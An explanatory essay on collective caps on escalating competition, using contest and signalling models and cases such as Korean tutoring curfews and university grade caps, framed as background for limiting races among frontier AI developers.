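# Collective caps on competitive escalation in AI development

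## Why competition for rank raises the cost of entry

A collective cap limits some input, output or speed for all the main competitors in a field at once. People usually propose one when competitors are escalating, meaning that each one's added effort makes the others add effort too, so everyone's costs rise while the ranking barely changes. Navies have competed this way over warships, and students over schooling. Many observers now describe the development of advanced AI in similar terms, since a few companies keep spending more to stay level with one another. Some of these observers have asked whether a cap would help.

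The escalation comes from positional competition, in which the reward depends on a competitor's rank rather than the absolute level it reaches. Educational credentials are the standard example. Economists and sociologists have argued about them for half a century, so the mechanism and its weak points are fairly well known.

### Three hundred applicants

Suppose that 300 people apply for 100 jobs and the employer ranks them by years of schooling. The hundredth person on the list has 16 years, which is the entry threshold, the least a newcomer must have to be considered. Now all 300 go back to school for two more years. Their order stays the same, so the employer hires the same 100 people, but the entry threshold rises to 18 years. The applicants have spent 600 more person-years in school, 400 of them by the 200 people who would have been rejected either way.

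Each applicant's choice is reasonable. An applicant with 15 years of schooling could overtake the hundredth person by adding two, if nobody else added any. The hundredth person therefore has to add years to keep a job that was already within reach. Anyone who stops at 16 while the rest continue falls behind every rival who started with more than 14. The 600 years were wasted only if the extra schooling taught nobody anything useful, which is the most disputed point in the subject.

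### Scarce jobs and defensive schooling

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but did not define it neatly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reconstructs the idea as a scarce good whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed, at least in the short or medium term and without a loss of quality. Old Master paintings and leadership jobs are examples. Economic growth gives more people more manufactured goods, but Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, the part of his book on such goods, that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's wish for a leading position. When too many people want the same jobs, employers screen harder and candidates need more schooling to get posts that used to require less. Kimhi and Harel Ben Shahar (2019), in *Higher Education*, quote Hirsch's image for this: "when everyone stands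 on tiptoe, no one can see better." The candidates as a group lose because they put in more effort for the same number of jobs.

Another economist, Lester Thurow, had described this competition from the applicant's side four years earlier, in a passage that Econlib (2013) reprints. Thurow wrote that a neighbour's extra education can never hurt a worker's prospects if workers compete on wages, but it can if they compete for jobs, which makes education a "defensive necessity". Workers study longer because their income will fall if others do so and they do not, even though none of them would have needed the extra years if nobody had taken them. The faster the educated group grows, the more pressing this defensive education becomes.

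Robert Frank defines a positional good as one whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind, such as a suit for a job interview or a house near a good school. One person's spending on such a good harms everyone else's standing, an effect economists call a positional externality. If you wear a better suit to the interview, mine looks worse. Frank and Hirsch explain many of the same facts, but Tyssedal points out a difference that matters for choosing a remedy. On Hirsch's account, the wasteful competition arises even among people who care nothing for status, because the prize is scarce, so telling applicants to worry less about what others have would not help them much.

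### Why employers ask for the credential

An employer may rank applicants by schooling without believing that schooling makes them better workers. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows why with a small model. Half of the applicants produce 1 unit of output and half produce 2, and the employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Education of level y costs the less productive group y and the more productive group only y/2, because they find study easier. Education raises nobody's output. The employer believes that anyone with education of at least y* belongs to the more productive group, so it pays them 2 and everyone else 1.

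Less productive workers will get no education as long as 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers will acquire exactly y* as long as 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any y* between 1 and 2, and at any such level experience confirms the employer's belief. Raising the threshold within this range improves the sorting "not one bit", as Spence put it, because the employer already sorts applicants perfectly. But raising it from 1.1 to 1.9 increases what the more productive workers spend on education from 0.55 to 0.95.

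Without signalling, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5. The productive workers keep less than that even at the lowest workable threshold, so in this example everyone would prefer to have no credential. Spence remarked that a coalition might profitably form and upset the arrangement, which is an early version of the idea of a collective cap. This unanimity depends on the share of applicants who are productive. If only a quarter are, the average wage without signalling is 1.25, while at a threshold of 1.1 the productive quarter keep 1.45, so they would vote to retain the credential.

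Spence also granted that matching people to the right jobs benefits society, so signaling should be compared with the other available ways of sorting people. Autor (2016), in *Education, Human Capital, and Labor Market Signaling*, concludes more generally that a free market can supply too much information, since the information people disclose may be worth less than it costs them to disclose it.

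The model does not explain why a threshold would rise. Any y* in the range can persist indefinitely, and the employer has no fixed number of places to fill. The upward pressure comes from the scarcity of jobs that Hirsch describes and from students who, in Thurow's account, get more education to protect their position.

That upward drift is usually called credential inflation. As more people hold a qualification, employers ask for a higher one for the same work. The term is closely associated with the sociologist Randall Collins and his book *The Credential Society* (1979). According to *AI and the Sustainability of the Signaling and Human Capital Roles* (2024), the share of 25- to 34-year-olds with a tertiary qualification rose by an average of 21.3 percentage points across the OECD countries between 2000 and 2022, an increase of more than four-fifths. Kimhi and Harel Ben Shahar report a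 comparison of American online job advertisements from 2007 and 2012 in which demand for a bachelor's degree grew in all 41 occupations surveyed. The share of jobs requiring one rose from 40 to 55 per cent for dental hygienists and from 65 to 84 per cent for purchasing managers.

Harder jobs may explain some of the increase in required credentials, but *Credentialism at Work* (Harris, 2025) gives a reason to doubt that they explain all of it. Employers raise the credentials they require for the same job when unemployment is high and lower them when it is low, and the skills a job needs are unlikely to follow the business cycle so closely. The same finding weakens the comparison of 2007 with 2012, because those years fall on either side of a deep recession and some of the increase may have been temporary. Whether the increase was temporary or lasting, the number of applicants per job affects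 the credentials employers require.

### Hockey helmets and the wish for a rule

People may keep escalating even when everyone would be better off with less, because they fear that stopping alone would put them at a disadvantage. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) begins with a *Newsweek* story about ice hockey players who still went without helmets after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a stick. Some were vain, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that going without was foolish, but said that he did so because the others did and that nobody would mind if the league made them all wear one. Another, Don Awrey, said he would start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not. A column in the Taipei Times (2005) later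 observed that players left to themselves skate without helmets, but almost always favour a rule requiring them in secret ballots.

A player can consistently refuse to wear a helmet and vote for a rule that requires one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a helmet is worth 1 to its wearer in safety, and a bareheaded player has an edge worth 2 over a helmeted one. Let p be the share of the other players who wear helmets. A bareheaded player gets 2p from the edge over helmeted opponents. A helmeted player gets 1 for safety and loses 2(1 − p) to bareheaded opponents, for a total of 2p − 1. Going bareheaded is therefore better by 1, whatever the others do. But if everyone goes bareheaded, each player gets 0, and if everyone wears a helmet, each gets 1, so every player is better off under the rule.

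Schelling used k for the size of the smallest group whose members do better by holding back than if nobody had held back, even though outsiders carry on as before. In the helmet example, k is a little over half the league, because 2p − 1 rises above zero once p passes one half. The outsiders still do better than the members, which causes resentment. In other situations k includes everyone, and an agreement that leaves out even one competitor does not benefit those who sign it. Outsiders can also undo the benefit of restraint, as in Schelling's example of whaling, where no number of restrained whalers will benefit if enough others go on catching all they can.

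An agreement of this kind is not self-enforcing, because once all the players wear helmets, each can still gain by taking his off. Schelling therefore classed such cases among those that need coercion, an enforceable contract, or some way of making each person's choice conditional on everyone else's. A rule can also help by changing how others see a player who wears a helmet. He may look cowardly if he chooses to wear it, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet that the league requires. Schelling's players are all identical, which makes agreement look easier than it is, because a leader and a straggler may want quite different rules.

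### Caps, restraint and minimum standards

Unilateral restraint means holding back without a matching commitment from rivals. An applicant who does this by stopping at 16 years of schooling saves two of the 600 person-years but may lose the job. Under a collective cap, the rivals stop too, so no applicant gains an advantage from another's restraint.

A minimum standard sets a floor without limiting competition above it. A law requiring every applicant to have 16 years of schooling would turn the entry threshold into a legal one and exclude those with less, but applicants could still go on to 18. A cap stops competitors from going further in the dimension where they are trying to outdo one another. The helmet rule is a cap, even though it requires a piece of equipment, because players were competing by risking injury to move faster and see better, and the rule limits that risk.

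Caps can be hard, forbidding anyone to exceed the limit, or soft, allowing it for a fee. Kimhi and Harel Ben Shahar suggest something close to each for education. They would forbid employers to ask for a degree, at least early in hiring, unless the business really needs one, and would charge employers a fee for hiring people with more education than the job requires. They reject a tax on higher education itself because it would fall hardest on those who can least afford to study. Tutoring bans and grade quotas are similar measures. All of these measures face the same difficulty, which the example of the 300 applicants illustrates. If the employer may count no more than 16 years of education, applicants with 14 or 15 can still catch up, and before long far more than 100 people are tied at the limit. The employer must then choose on some other basis, and applicants will compete on that instead,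 which is known as substitution.

### How much of the cost is waste

The main objection to this argument is that schooling builds skill. On the human capital view, employers pay graduates more because graduates can do more, so a cap on schooling would leave everyone less skilled. Spence himself allowed that education might make people more productive.

As a rough estimate, ignoring fees and interest, suppose that all 300 applicants work somewhere for 40 years and that each year of study means a year's lost output. Their 600 years of study then equal 5 per cent of their 12,000 working years, so society gains if the schooling makes them more than 5 per cent more productive. *AI and the Sustainability of the Signaling and Human Capital Roles* gives the average private return to a year of schooling worldwide as 8.8 per cent, or about 18 per cent for two years. If that return is all skill, the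 escalation was worthwhile, but if four-fifths of it is signalling, the gain in skill is under 4 per cent and the applicants as a group have lost by it.

Published estimates vary widely enough to support either answer. *AI and the Sustainability of the Signaling and Human Capital Roles* reports estimates as high as 80 per cent for signalling's share of the labour-market reward. Other researchers look for a "sheepskin effect", the extra pay that comes with the diploma beyond what the years of study bring. Kimhi and Harel Ben Shahar cite a 1996 study in which the diploma accounts for up to a quarter of the return to sixteen years of schooling, and for more than half of the return to a college degree over a high school one. The second share is larger only because it is measured against the return to the last few years rather than all sixteen. A third method compares people with the same measured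 skills. Across 23 countries, controlling for numeracy lowers the estimated return to a year of schooling by about 20 per cent.

The remaining 80 per cent cannot be read as signalling, because a numeracy test misses most of what a nurse or a lawyer learns, and some people are good with numbers for reasons unconnected with school. The diploma method could err in either direction, because people who finish a degree may differ from those who drop out in ways that matter at work, while the years before graduation may also carry a signal. The researchers are measuring different things, and the 2024 review calls the underlying question open and perhaps unresolvable. The case for a cap requires that the last year or two of schooling cost more than they add once everyone has taken them, not that schooling be worthless.

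### Terms for the case of AI

In AI, the competitors are frontier developers, companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability then available. Instead of years at school, they mainly accumulate training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s means operations per second and measures speed. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and each token (a fragment of text) in its training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can find and exploit a software flaw. Certification is a finding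 by an auditor, evaluator or agency that a model or developer meets a stated requirement. A developer can run any number of evaluations without being certified.

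## What a cap does to a contest

Economists study competition for a fixed reward with models they call contests. The rivals put in effort, one of them wins, and the losers do not get their effort back. With these models, we can calculate how much effort each rival would put in with and without a cap. The results depend mostly on how evenly matched the rivals are and on how much a small lead in effort raises the chance of winning.

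### Four equal rivals

In Gordon Tullock's standard contest model from 1980, n rivals compete for a prize worth V, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. If one rival spends x on effort and the others spend Y in total, that rival's expected net gain is V·x/(x + Y) − x.

One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises the expected prize by V·Y/(x + Y)², so a rival keeps spending until that gain falls to 1. Identical rivals all stop at the same x, so Y = (n − 1)x, and substituting this into the condition gives x = V(n − 1)/n². *The theory of contests* (Corchón, 2007) derives the same result from a more general formula and shows that no other equilibrium exists.

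With a prize of 100 and four rivals, each spends 18.75, wins 25 on average and so keeps 6.25. Together they spend 75 to compete for 100. If a cap limits each rival to 5, another unit of effort at that level would still bring in 3.75, so all four spend the full 5. Each still wins one time in four but now keeps 20 on average. Each could gain by secretly spending more while the others kept to the cap. *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* cites surveys reporting that people in laboratory contests often spend more than the equilibrium amount, so the saving may be larger in practice.

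This calculation assumes that nobody else joins. Corchón also considers free entry, where people can choose between the contest and productive work. If the work pays 6.25, exactly four people compete when there is no cap. A cap of 5 would let each of them keep 20, so others join until there are eight competitors keeping 7.5 each. With a ninth, each would keep about 6.1, less than the work pays. Total spending is then 40 with eight competitors, and the four newcomers have given up work worth 25. All eight people together are only 10 better off than without the cap, whereas the original four would have gained 55 if entry had been closed.

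### How a cap can raise spending

When the rivals are unequal, a cap can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Caps on Political Lobbying* (Che and Gale, 1998) showed this for two lobbyists competing for a political favour such as a government contract. It modelled the competition as an all-pay auction, in which the highest spender wins outright and everyone pays. If we raise each rival's effort to a power R before working out the shares, R = 1 gives Tullock's raffle and an infinite R gives the all-pay auction, as *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* explains. The larger R is, the more a small lead in effort counts.

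Suppose the stronger lobbyist values the prize at 100 and the weaker one values it at 50. The weaker will never spend more than 50, so the stronger can guarantee a win, and a profit of almost 50, by spending just over 50. But neither can settle on a fixed amount, because the other would either spend slightly more or drop out, so both randomise. The stronger picks any amount between 0 and 50 with equal likelihood, averaging 25. The weaker spends nothing half the time and otherwise picks in the same way, averaging 12.5. Together they spend 37.5 on average, and the stronger wins 75 per cent of the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone. For example, if the weaker spends b, the chance of winning is b/50, and since the prize is worth 50 to the weaker, that chance is worth b, the same as the amount spent.

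Under a cap of 22, the stronger lobbyist can no longer outspend a rival who spends the maximum. The weaker lobbyist can spend 22 for an even chance at a prize worth 50. That chance is worth 25, so staying out is no longer the better choice. Both spend 22, and their total spending rises to 44. The table compares this with a lower cap and with a soft cap, where each unit spent above 22 incurs a fine of 1.

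| Rule | Total outlay | Stronger's chance of winning | Stronger keeps | Weaker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 37.5 | 75% | 50 | 0 |
| Hard cap of 22 | 44 | 50% | 28 | 3 |
| Hard cap of 10 | 20 | 50% | 40 | 15 |
| Fine on spending above 22 | 37.5, including 5.9 in fines | 75% | 50 | 0 |

Any hard cap between 18.75 and 25 raises total spending in this example. A lower cap reduces it, and a cap between 25 and 50 changes neither the total nor the odds. Under any cap below 25, the lobbyist who values the prize less wins it more often than without a cap. Che and Gale count this as a loss to society if the lobbyists' valuations match society's, but they note that the two may differ. For example, consumers lobbying against a corporation tend to leave the effort to one another, so they spend less than their shared stake would justify, and a cap that improves their odds may benefit society.

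A cap can also bring in rivals who would otherwise have stayed out. If there were a third lobbyist who valued the prize at 45, only the two who valued it most would spend anything without a cap. Under a cap of 14, all three would spend the full amount, for a total of 42, because even the third lobbyist's one-in-three chance of winning 45 is worth 15. Che and Gale suggest that limits on each firm's research and development could also raise total spending and shorten the expected time to an innovation. A cap meant to slow a race could then speed it up.

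In Tullock's raffle, the lobbyists who value the prize at 100 and 50 spend 22.2 and 11.1 without a cap, and every cap that binds lowers the total. The weaker lobbyist may spend a little more when the stronger one has to cut back, but never more than 12.5, which is too little to make up the difference. So a cap can raise total spending only in a contest where a slight lead is decisive.

The effect of a cap also depends on the number of rivals. Olszewski and Siegel (2016), in *Bid Caps in Contests*, proved that a hard cap always reduces total effort in a sufficiently large contest, as long as each further unit of effort is no more burdensome than the one before. A small change in the cap can abruptly draw in the weaker of two unequal rivals, because each faces a different opponent. No such jump occurs among thousands of rivals, who all face nearly the same field. The exception is a contest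 in which the last units of effort are much more burdensome than the first. A cap then relieves the leaders of a large burden while cutting their effort only slightly, and many people below them try harder. Total effort can rise even though no contestant is worse off.

A contest among a few AI companies of unequal strength is more like the one between the two lobbyists than like a national examination, so we can't rule out on theory alone that a cap would raise spending. The effect depends largely on whether a company with a slight lead wins nearly all the customers or only a few more than the next company.

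### Caps that competitors can exceed

Real caps are seldom as rigid as the one in Che and Gale's model. Kaplan and Wettstein (2006), in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Comment*, give several examples. Ehud Barak won Israel's 1999 election even though his party broke campaign finance law, for which it was fined 3.2 million dollars. British footballers recalled that clubs under a salary cap had paid them cash in brown envelopes. The University of Oregon followed strict rules on recruiting student athletes but spent 3 million dollars on a football locker room.

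In cases like these a competitor can exceed the cap but faces a fine, the risk of punishment or a less efficient way of competing. Kaplan and Wettstein found that, if these consequences are the same for everyone, the cap lowers the rivals' bids but leaves their total spending and their odds unchanged. Each rival can be thought of as choosing how much to spend in total, which then determines the bid. Since both have the same costs, whoever spends more also bids more, with or without the cap, so neither has a reason to change their spending. In the last row of the table, the weaker lobbyist is still willing to spend up to 50, but that now buys a bid of only 36, and the other 14 goes to fines. Society may benefit if the government puts the fines to good use, but the lobbyists gain nothing.

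Che and Gale answered in *Caps on Political Lobbying: Reply* that this neutrality can fail when rivals have different costs. Suppose two lobbyists both value the prize at 50, but one can raise money at half the other's cost. Without a cap, their combined costs average 25. A fine of 1 for each unit spent above 30 leaves this total unchanged, because the better fund-raiser also raises the money for the fine at half the cost. But a penalty that money cannot cover, such as time in prison, reduces the better fund-raiser's advantage if both dread it equally. If that penalty is equivalent to a loss of 1 for each unit above 30, their combined costs rise to an average of 30.

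The same thing can happen through substitution. A limit on money may constrain a stronger lobbyist who relies mainly on money but not a rival who relies on personal effort. The stronger lobbyist then has to compete in a less efficient way, which narrows the gap between them and raises the total money and effort they spend. Throughout this exchange, the effect of a rule depends on whether it brings unequal rivals closer together, since closely matched rivals fight harder.

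### Leaders, challengers and entry

A leader may oppose a cap even when the cap would save everybody money. In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, the stronger lobbyist keeps 50 without a cap and less than that under any cap low enough to change the odds. If the weaker lobbyist's valuation is 80, the stronger keeps 20 without a cap. A cap of 10 leaves the stronger with 40 and the weaker with 30, so both would agree to it. In this model a leader can gain from a cap only if its valuation is less than twice the challenger's. In Tullock's raffle the limit is about 2.4 times. Above that limit, Corchón shows, the leader does better by competing than by taking an even chance for free, so it would not accept any cap that equalises effort.

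In these examples the leader is ahead because it wants the prize more. A company may instead be ahead because of earlier work, and then a cap can protect it. For example, two rivals might compete in a raffle for a prize of 100, with one starting with 10 units of effort from earlier years. Without a cap, both build up to a total of 25. The leader adds 15 and the challenger adds 25, so the head start saves the leader money but leaves their chances equal.

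If a cap now limits each of them to 5 units of new effort, the leader reaches 15 and the challenger only 5, so the leader wins 75 per cent of the time. The leader keeps 70, up from 35 with no cap, while the challenger keeps 20, down from 25. If the cap instead limits the total level reached to 15, the leader may add 5 and the challenger 15. Their chances stay equal, and they keep 45 and 35, each 10 more than with no cap. Limits on the pace of new work therefore tend to preserve a lead, while limits on the level reached allow others to catch up. Where old work quickly becomes obsolete, a lead preserved by a limit on pace will fade.

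A contestant can also have a lead because whoever awards the prize favours it. In *Politician Preferences and Caps on Political Lobbying*, Pastine and Pastine gave the politician in Che and Gale's model an opinion, and found that a cap always helps the lobbyist he already agrees with, whichever lobbyist values the prize more. They also found that once a cap binds, tightening it always reduces expected contributions, unlike in the original model. Customers may similarly favour a supplier they are used to. These results give some theoretical support to the common charge that rules on AI protect established companies, although much depends on what the rules limit.

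Uncapped escalation also keeps newcomers out. The economist John Sutton explained how in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). A sunk cost is one that a firm cannot recover if it leaves the market. Some sunk costs, such as the price of a basic factory, are roughly the same whatever the firm's rivals do, so a market has room for more firms as it grows. Sutton called others, such as advertising and research, endogenous, because firms choose how much to spend to attract customers from one another. When a market with these costs grows, winning customers becomes more valuable and the existing firms spend more. This raises the cost of competing, so the number of firms may hardly grow. Sutton found evidence for this in 20 food and drink industries across six countries, where markets with heavy advertising stayed concentrated even when they were large.

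In one version of Tullock's contest, the market has room for no more than three equal firms, however large the prize. Let R be 1.4, so that doubling one's effort multiplies one's weight in the draw by about 2.6. Three equal firms can then make a small profit, but four firms spending the amount given by the formula would together spend more than the whole prize. With a prize of 100 and a cap of 5, a fourth firm could enter and keep 20, before any other setup costs. So a cap on effort can make entry easier, even while a cap on the pace of new work protects the firms that are already ahead.

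### A tax or a coarser ranking

A tax can reduce effort as much as a hard cap does, but it distributes the gains differently. In the example with four rivals, a tax of 2.75 on each unit of effort raises the unit cost to 3.75, and each rival cuts its effort from 18.75 to 5. But each also pays 13.75 in tax, so it keeps 6.25, the same as before. The total saving of 55 that the rivals would have kept under a cap goes to the government, unless the government returns it to them in payments that do not depend on their effort. Competitors are therefore likely to prefer a cap, while a finance ministry might prefer the tax.

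A cap and a tax also go wrong in different ways if the regulator misjudges the contest. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) is the classic analysis of this problem. A cap fixes the amount of an activity but not what it will cost firms to stay within it, while a tax fixes the price of going further but not the amount. Suppose the prize turns out to be worth 200 rather than 100. Each rival's effort then doubles to 10 under the tax but stays at 5 under the cap. If effort does little harm up to 8 and grave harm beyond that, the cap is much safer. If the harm rises steadily and the effort also has some use, a tax may be better, because it lets rivals do more when more is worth doing. Weitzman's general rule is to fix the quantity when the marginal benefit of restraint changes more steeply than its marginal cost, and otherwise to fix the price.

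Another remedy makes small gains in rank worthless without limiting effort directly. In *Pareto Improvements in the Contest for College Admissions*, Krishna, Lychagin and colleagues (2025) studied exams that decide who gets into which college. They propose giving everyone within a range of ranks the same score and allocating the corresponding college places among them by lottery. Students in that range then gain nothing by doing slightly better than one another, so they have less reason to cram.

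This can benefit even the best student in the group, who gives up a guaranteed place at a good college for a random one. In one example, the colleges' value to that student ranges evenly from 0 to 1, and able students are common (the share with ability below x is x²). In the ordinary contest, the best student wins a place worth 1, but competing with so many able rivals takes effort that offsets two-thirds of that value, leaving a net gain of one-third. A lottery over all the places is worth one-half and takes no effort. If able students were rare instead, the best student would face weaker competition and would lose from the lottery.

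Using data from Turkey, Krishna and colleagues estimated that pooling the lowest 63 per cent of scores would raise applicants' utility by about 32 per cent and leave no group worse off, judged before the lottery. People in a laboratory experiment based on the estimates behaved broadly as the theory predicted. The model assumes that students agree on which colleges are best, that they can control their scores exactly, and that cramming teaches them nothing of direct use. Pooling also requires someone who controls the ranking. Examiners can withhold exact scores, but stopping customers from comparing competing companies' products would be much harder.

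### Effort that helps or harms others

In all these models, the rivals care only about their own prize and their own costs. A cap that is good for them may still be bad for everyone else, because some of the effort it prevents would have been useful. Corchón accounts for part of this with a prize that grows with the rivals' effort. If each unit of effort in the four-rival example adds half a unit to the prize, each rival spends 37.5 and keeps only 6.25. A cap of 5 lets each keep 22.5, so they would vote for it even though it shrinks the prize from 175 to 110.

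Customers and other outsiders have no say in the cap. In the original example, the cap cuts total effort from 75 to 20, which saves the rivals 55. If each unit of that effort would have brought outsiders a benefit of more than 1, through such things as better medicines or cheaper software, outsiders lose more from the cap than the rivals gain. Corchón similarly distinguishes contests that produce nothing of value, such as a fight for monopoly rights, which a government would want to stop, from research contests, which it might want to subsidise.

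Effort can also put others in danger, and then a cap is worth more to society than to the rivals. If each unit of effort exposes outsiders to an expected harm of 2, the same cap prevents an expected harm of 110 in addition to saving the rivals 55. A cap might be justified on these grounds even if all the effort were productive and the rivals opposed any limit.

Whether a cap reduces danger also depends on whether the danger grows with everyone's combined effort or with the effort of whichever rival goes furthest. In the all-pay auction with valuations of 100 and 50, the cap of 22 raises total effort from 37.5 to 44, but it lowers the higher spender's effort from an average of about 29 to 22, and the most that anyone might spend from 50 to 22. This cap therefore increases the danger if accidents can happen wherever people are doing the work, but reduces it if the threat comes mainly from the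 most advanced system that anyone builds.

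## Caps tried in schools, navies and motor racing

Governments, colleges and a sports federation have capped several escalating competitions. Most of them kept some record of what happened next, but few of these records make it possible to separate the cap's effect from other changes at the time. The best evidence comes from South Korea and from Wellesley College in Massachusetts, where a rule affected only some competitors, so researchers could compare them with the rest.

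### Tutoring in South Korea and China

South Korean families pay for private lessons because graduates of a few universities get the best jobs, and those universities select students mainly by school marks and one annual examination. The government first removed competition at earlier stages, abolishing middle school entrance examinations in 1969 and assigning pupils to high schools by lottery from 1974, but spending on tutoring did not fall. In 1980 it banned private tutoring altogether. *Regulating private tutoring consumption in Korea* (Choi and Choi, 2016) reports that parents kept hiring tutors illegally and that tutors charged extra for the risk, which put lessons further out of reach of poorer families.

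The government then relaxed the ban in stages, starting with university students and licensed cram schools (hagwon). Between 1980 and 2000 the number of hagwon grew from 381 to 14,043, and their enrolment from 118,000 to nearly 1.4 million. In 2000 the Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban because it restricted the rights of parents and children too broadly.

A narrower cap followed in 2006, when provincial and city education offices gained the legal power to set closing times for hagwon. By 2009 all of them had done so. The same court upheld the curfews that year, and the government paid citizens to report academies that stayed open late. Some regions later made the closing time earlier, in most cases moving it from midnight to 10 p.m., while others did not change it. Choi and Choi compared how tutoring changed in the two sets of regions from 2009 to 2012, using survey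 data on 190,276 middle and high school students.

High school students in the regions with earlier closing times spent nearly a fifth less on hagwon, relative to those in the other regions. Neither their total spending on tutoring nor their hours of tutoring fell by a statistically significant amount. The result for hours is firmer, because the margin of error rules out a fall of more than about 17 minutes a week. For total spending, it allows anything from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about 4 per cent.

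The likely explanation is that families switched to one-to-one and small-group lessons, which cost more. Spending on these seems to have risen as spending on hagwon fell, but the evidence is weaker than Choi and Choi suggest. The rise is not statistically significant for high school students as a whole, and is only marginally significant for those from poorer families. The study also measures the effect of closing one or two hours earlier, not of having a curfew at all. The curfew may still have benefited students, because it was associated with more sleep in time-use surveys from the same years.

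Private education spending has since grown, from 18.2 trillion won in 2014 to 29.2 trillion in 2024, while the number of students fell by 18 per cent, according to The Korea Herald's *Elementary students fuel spike in private education spending*. The amount per student therefore nearly doubled before inflation. In 2025 the total dropped by 5.7 per cent to 27.5 trillion won. The education ministry credited its policies, but The Financial News (2026) reported that the country's main teachers' federation blamed stagnant incomes. The share of students taking lessons fell to 75.7 per cent, yet those who still took them paid more. High school students with tutoring spent an average of 793,000 won a month, up 2.6 per cent, according to Yonhap News's *韓国の学校外教育費が5年ぶり減少* (2026). The fall may already be over, as The Korea Daily's *Private Education Costs* (2026) reports that these costs rose by 7.1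 per cent for households with unmarried children, even though their disposable income fell by 2.9 per cent.

China went further than a curfew in July 2021. It ordered companies that tutored children in school subjects in the nine compulsory grades to become non-profit, barred them from raising money on the stock market, and banned such lessons at weekends and in school holidays. Local governments stopped licensing new companies. By February 2022 the education ministry counted 9,728 tutoring centres in these subjects, down from about 124,000. New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, dismissed 60,000 people and turned to selling groceries on livestreams.

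Those figures show that the state could close companies, which have premises and bank accounts, but not how much tutoring children received afterwards. Journalists soon found teachers charging higher prices for lessons in private homes, some while posing as domestic staff. In 2023 the ministry introduced fines of up to 100,000 yuan for unlicensed tutoring. How much of the old demand moved into private homes is hard to measure, because families have reason to hide illegal lessons and the rules covered the whole country at once, leaving no region for comparison. Senior high school students are past the compulsory grades, but they are a poor comparison group because the government told local officials to apply similar rules to their tutoring.

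### Limits on A grades

Unlike tutoring, grades escalate through competition among departments and colleges. Generous marking attracts students to a department and helps a college's graduates look better to employers, so each has a reason to match its rivals. Generous marks are easy to give, but once most students get an A, employers learn very little from the grade. A limit on A grades restrains this competition, though it can increase competition among students because the number of A's is fixed.

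Wellesley adopted such a limit in autumn 2004. The average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students could not exceed B+, or 3.33 on a four-point scale, although a teacher could justify an exception in writing. Science and economics departments already marked below that level, so only the others had to change. *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College* (Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana, 2014) compared the two groups of departments using about 104,000 grades from 1998 to 2008.

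Grades in the affected departments fell by about 0.17 points relative to the rest. Before the policy, 29 per cent of their grades were straight A's, and afterwards a student's chance of getting one dropped by 14 percentage points. Teachers did not give more very low grades to make room for A's. The fall was about twice as large for Black students and for students who had entered with low test scores. Butcher and colleagues note that one would expect this if bunching at the top had been hiding differences in performance, but greater anxiety about grades could also have contributed.

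Students responded by moving to other departments. Enrolment in the courses under the limit fell by nearly a fifth relative to courses in other departments, and the number of students majoring in the affected departments fell by about 30 per cent, with economics among the gainers. Advanced courses, which had no limit, showed no such change at the time, which suggests that the policy was responsible. These percentages exaggerate the loss, because a student who switches from history to economics lowers one group's count and raises the other's, and so is counted twice. Students also rated teachers in the affected departments lower, and the share "strongly recommending" them fell by 5 points from about 61 per cent.

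A department that marked strictly on its own would have faced these losses while other departments showed no similar restraint, so the college had to act as a whole. But Wellesley acted alone among colleges. Butcher and colleagues call this "unilateral disarmament" and report that students and recent graduates worried about competing with people from other institutions. The college attached an explanation of the policy to its transcripts. In autumn 2019, after fifteen years, it ended the limit and asked departments to discuss their grading every year instead (Shennan, 2019, *Changes to Wellesley College's Grading Policy*).

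Princeton tried a looser cap, also in 2004. Over time, A-range grades, including A-minus, should make up no more than 35 per cent of each department's course grades and 55 per cent of its grades for independent work (Eisgruber, 2013, *Charge to the Ad Hoc Committee to Review Policies Regarding Assessment*). The university set no penalty. A-range grades fell from 47.9 per cent of the total in 2002–03 to an average of 41.8 per cent in 2010–13, according to The Daily Princetonian's *As peer institutions consider changes, 'no plans' to cap A grades* (2026), so the university as a whole never reached its target.

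Some of that decline may have been unrelated to the guideline. A faculty committee that reviewed it in 2014 found that grades had started to fall a year before it took effect, as teachers became more aware of the problem. The committee also looked for harm to graduates' chances of jobs, fellowships and graduate school places, and found none it could measure (Princeton University, *Faculty committee recommends modifications in Princeton assessment and grading policies*). It still advised dropping the numerical limit because of the stress it caused. Students thought they were competing for a fixed supply of A's, and many believed that the limit applied to every course, when it applied only to a department's total. The faculty agreed to drop it in October 2014.

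By 2024–25, A-range grades had reached 66.7 per cent at Princeton, according to the Office of the Dean of the College's *Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*. The end of the guideline may not explain the increase, because grades also rose steeply at Harvard, which had no such guideline. Straight A's rose from 24 per cent of Harvard's undergraduate letter grades in 2005 to 60 per cent in 2025.

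In 2026 Harvard's faculty voted by 458 to 201 to limit A grades. Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Faculty Approve a Cap on A Grades* describes the rule, which starts in autumn 2027. Each course may give straight A's to 20 per cent of its students plus four more, so a seminar of 10 can award 6 and a lecture course of 200 can award 44. Teachers may give as many A-minuses as they like. They can avoid the limit by marking a course only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, but the faculty rejected a proposal to let them add a "satisfactory-plus" for the best work. In a student survey, 85 per cent of respondents opposed the cap.

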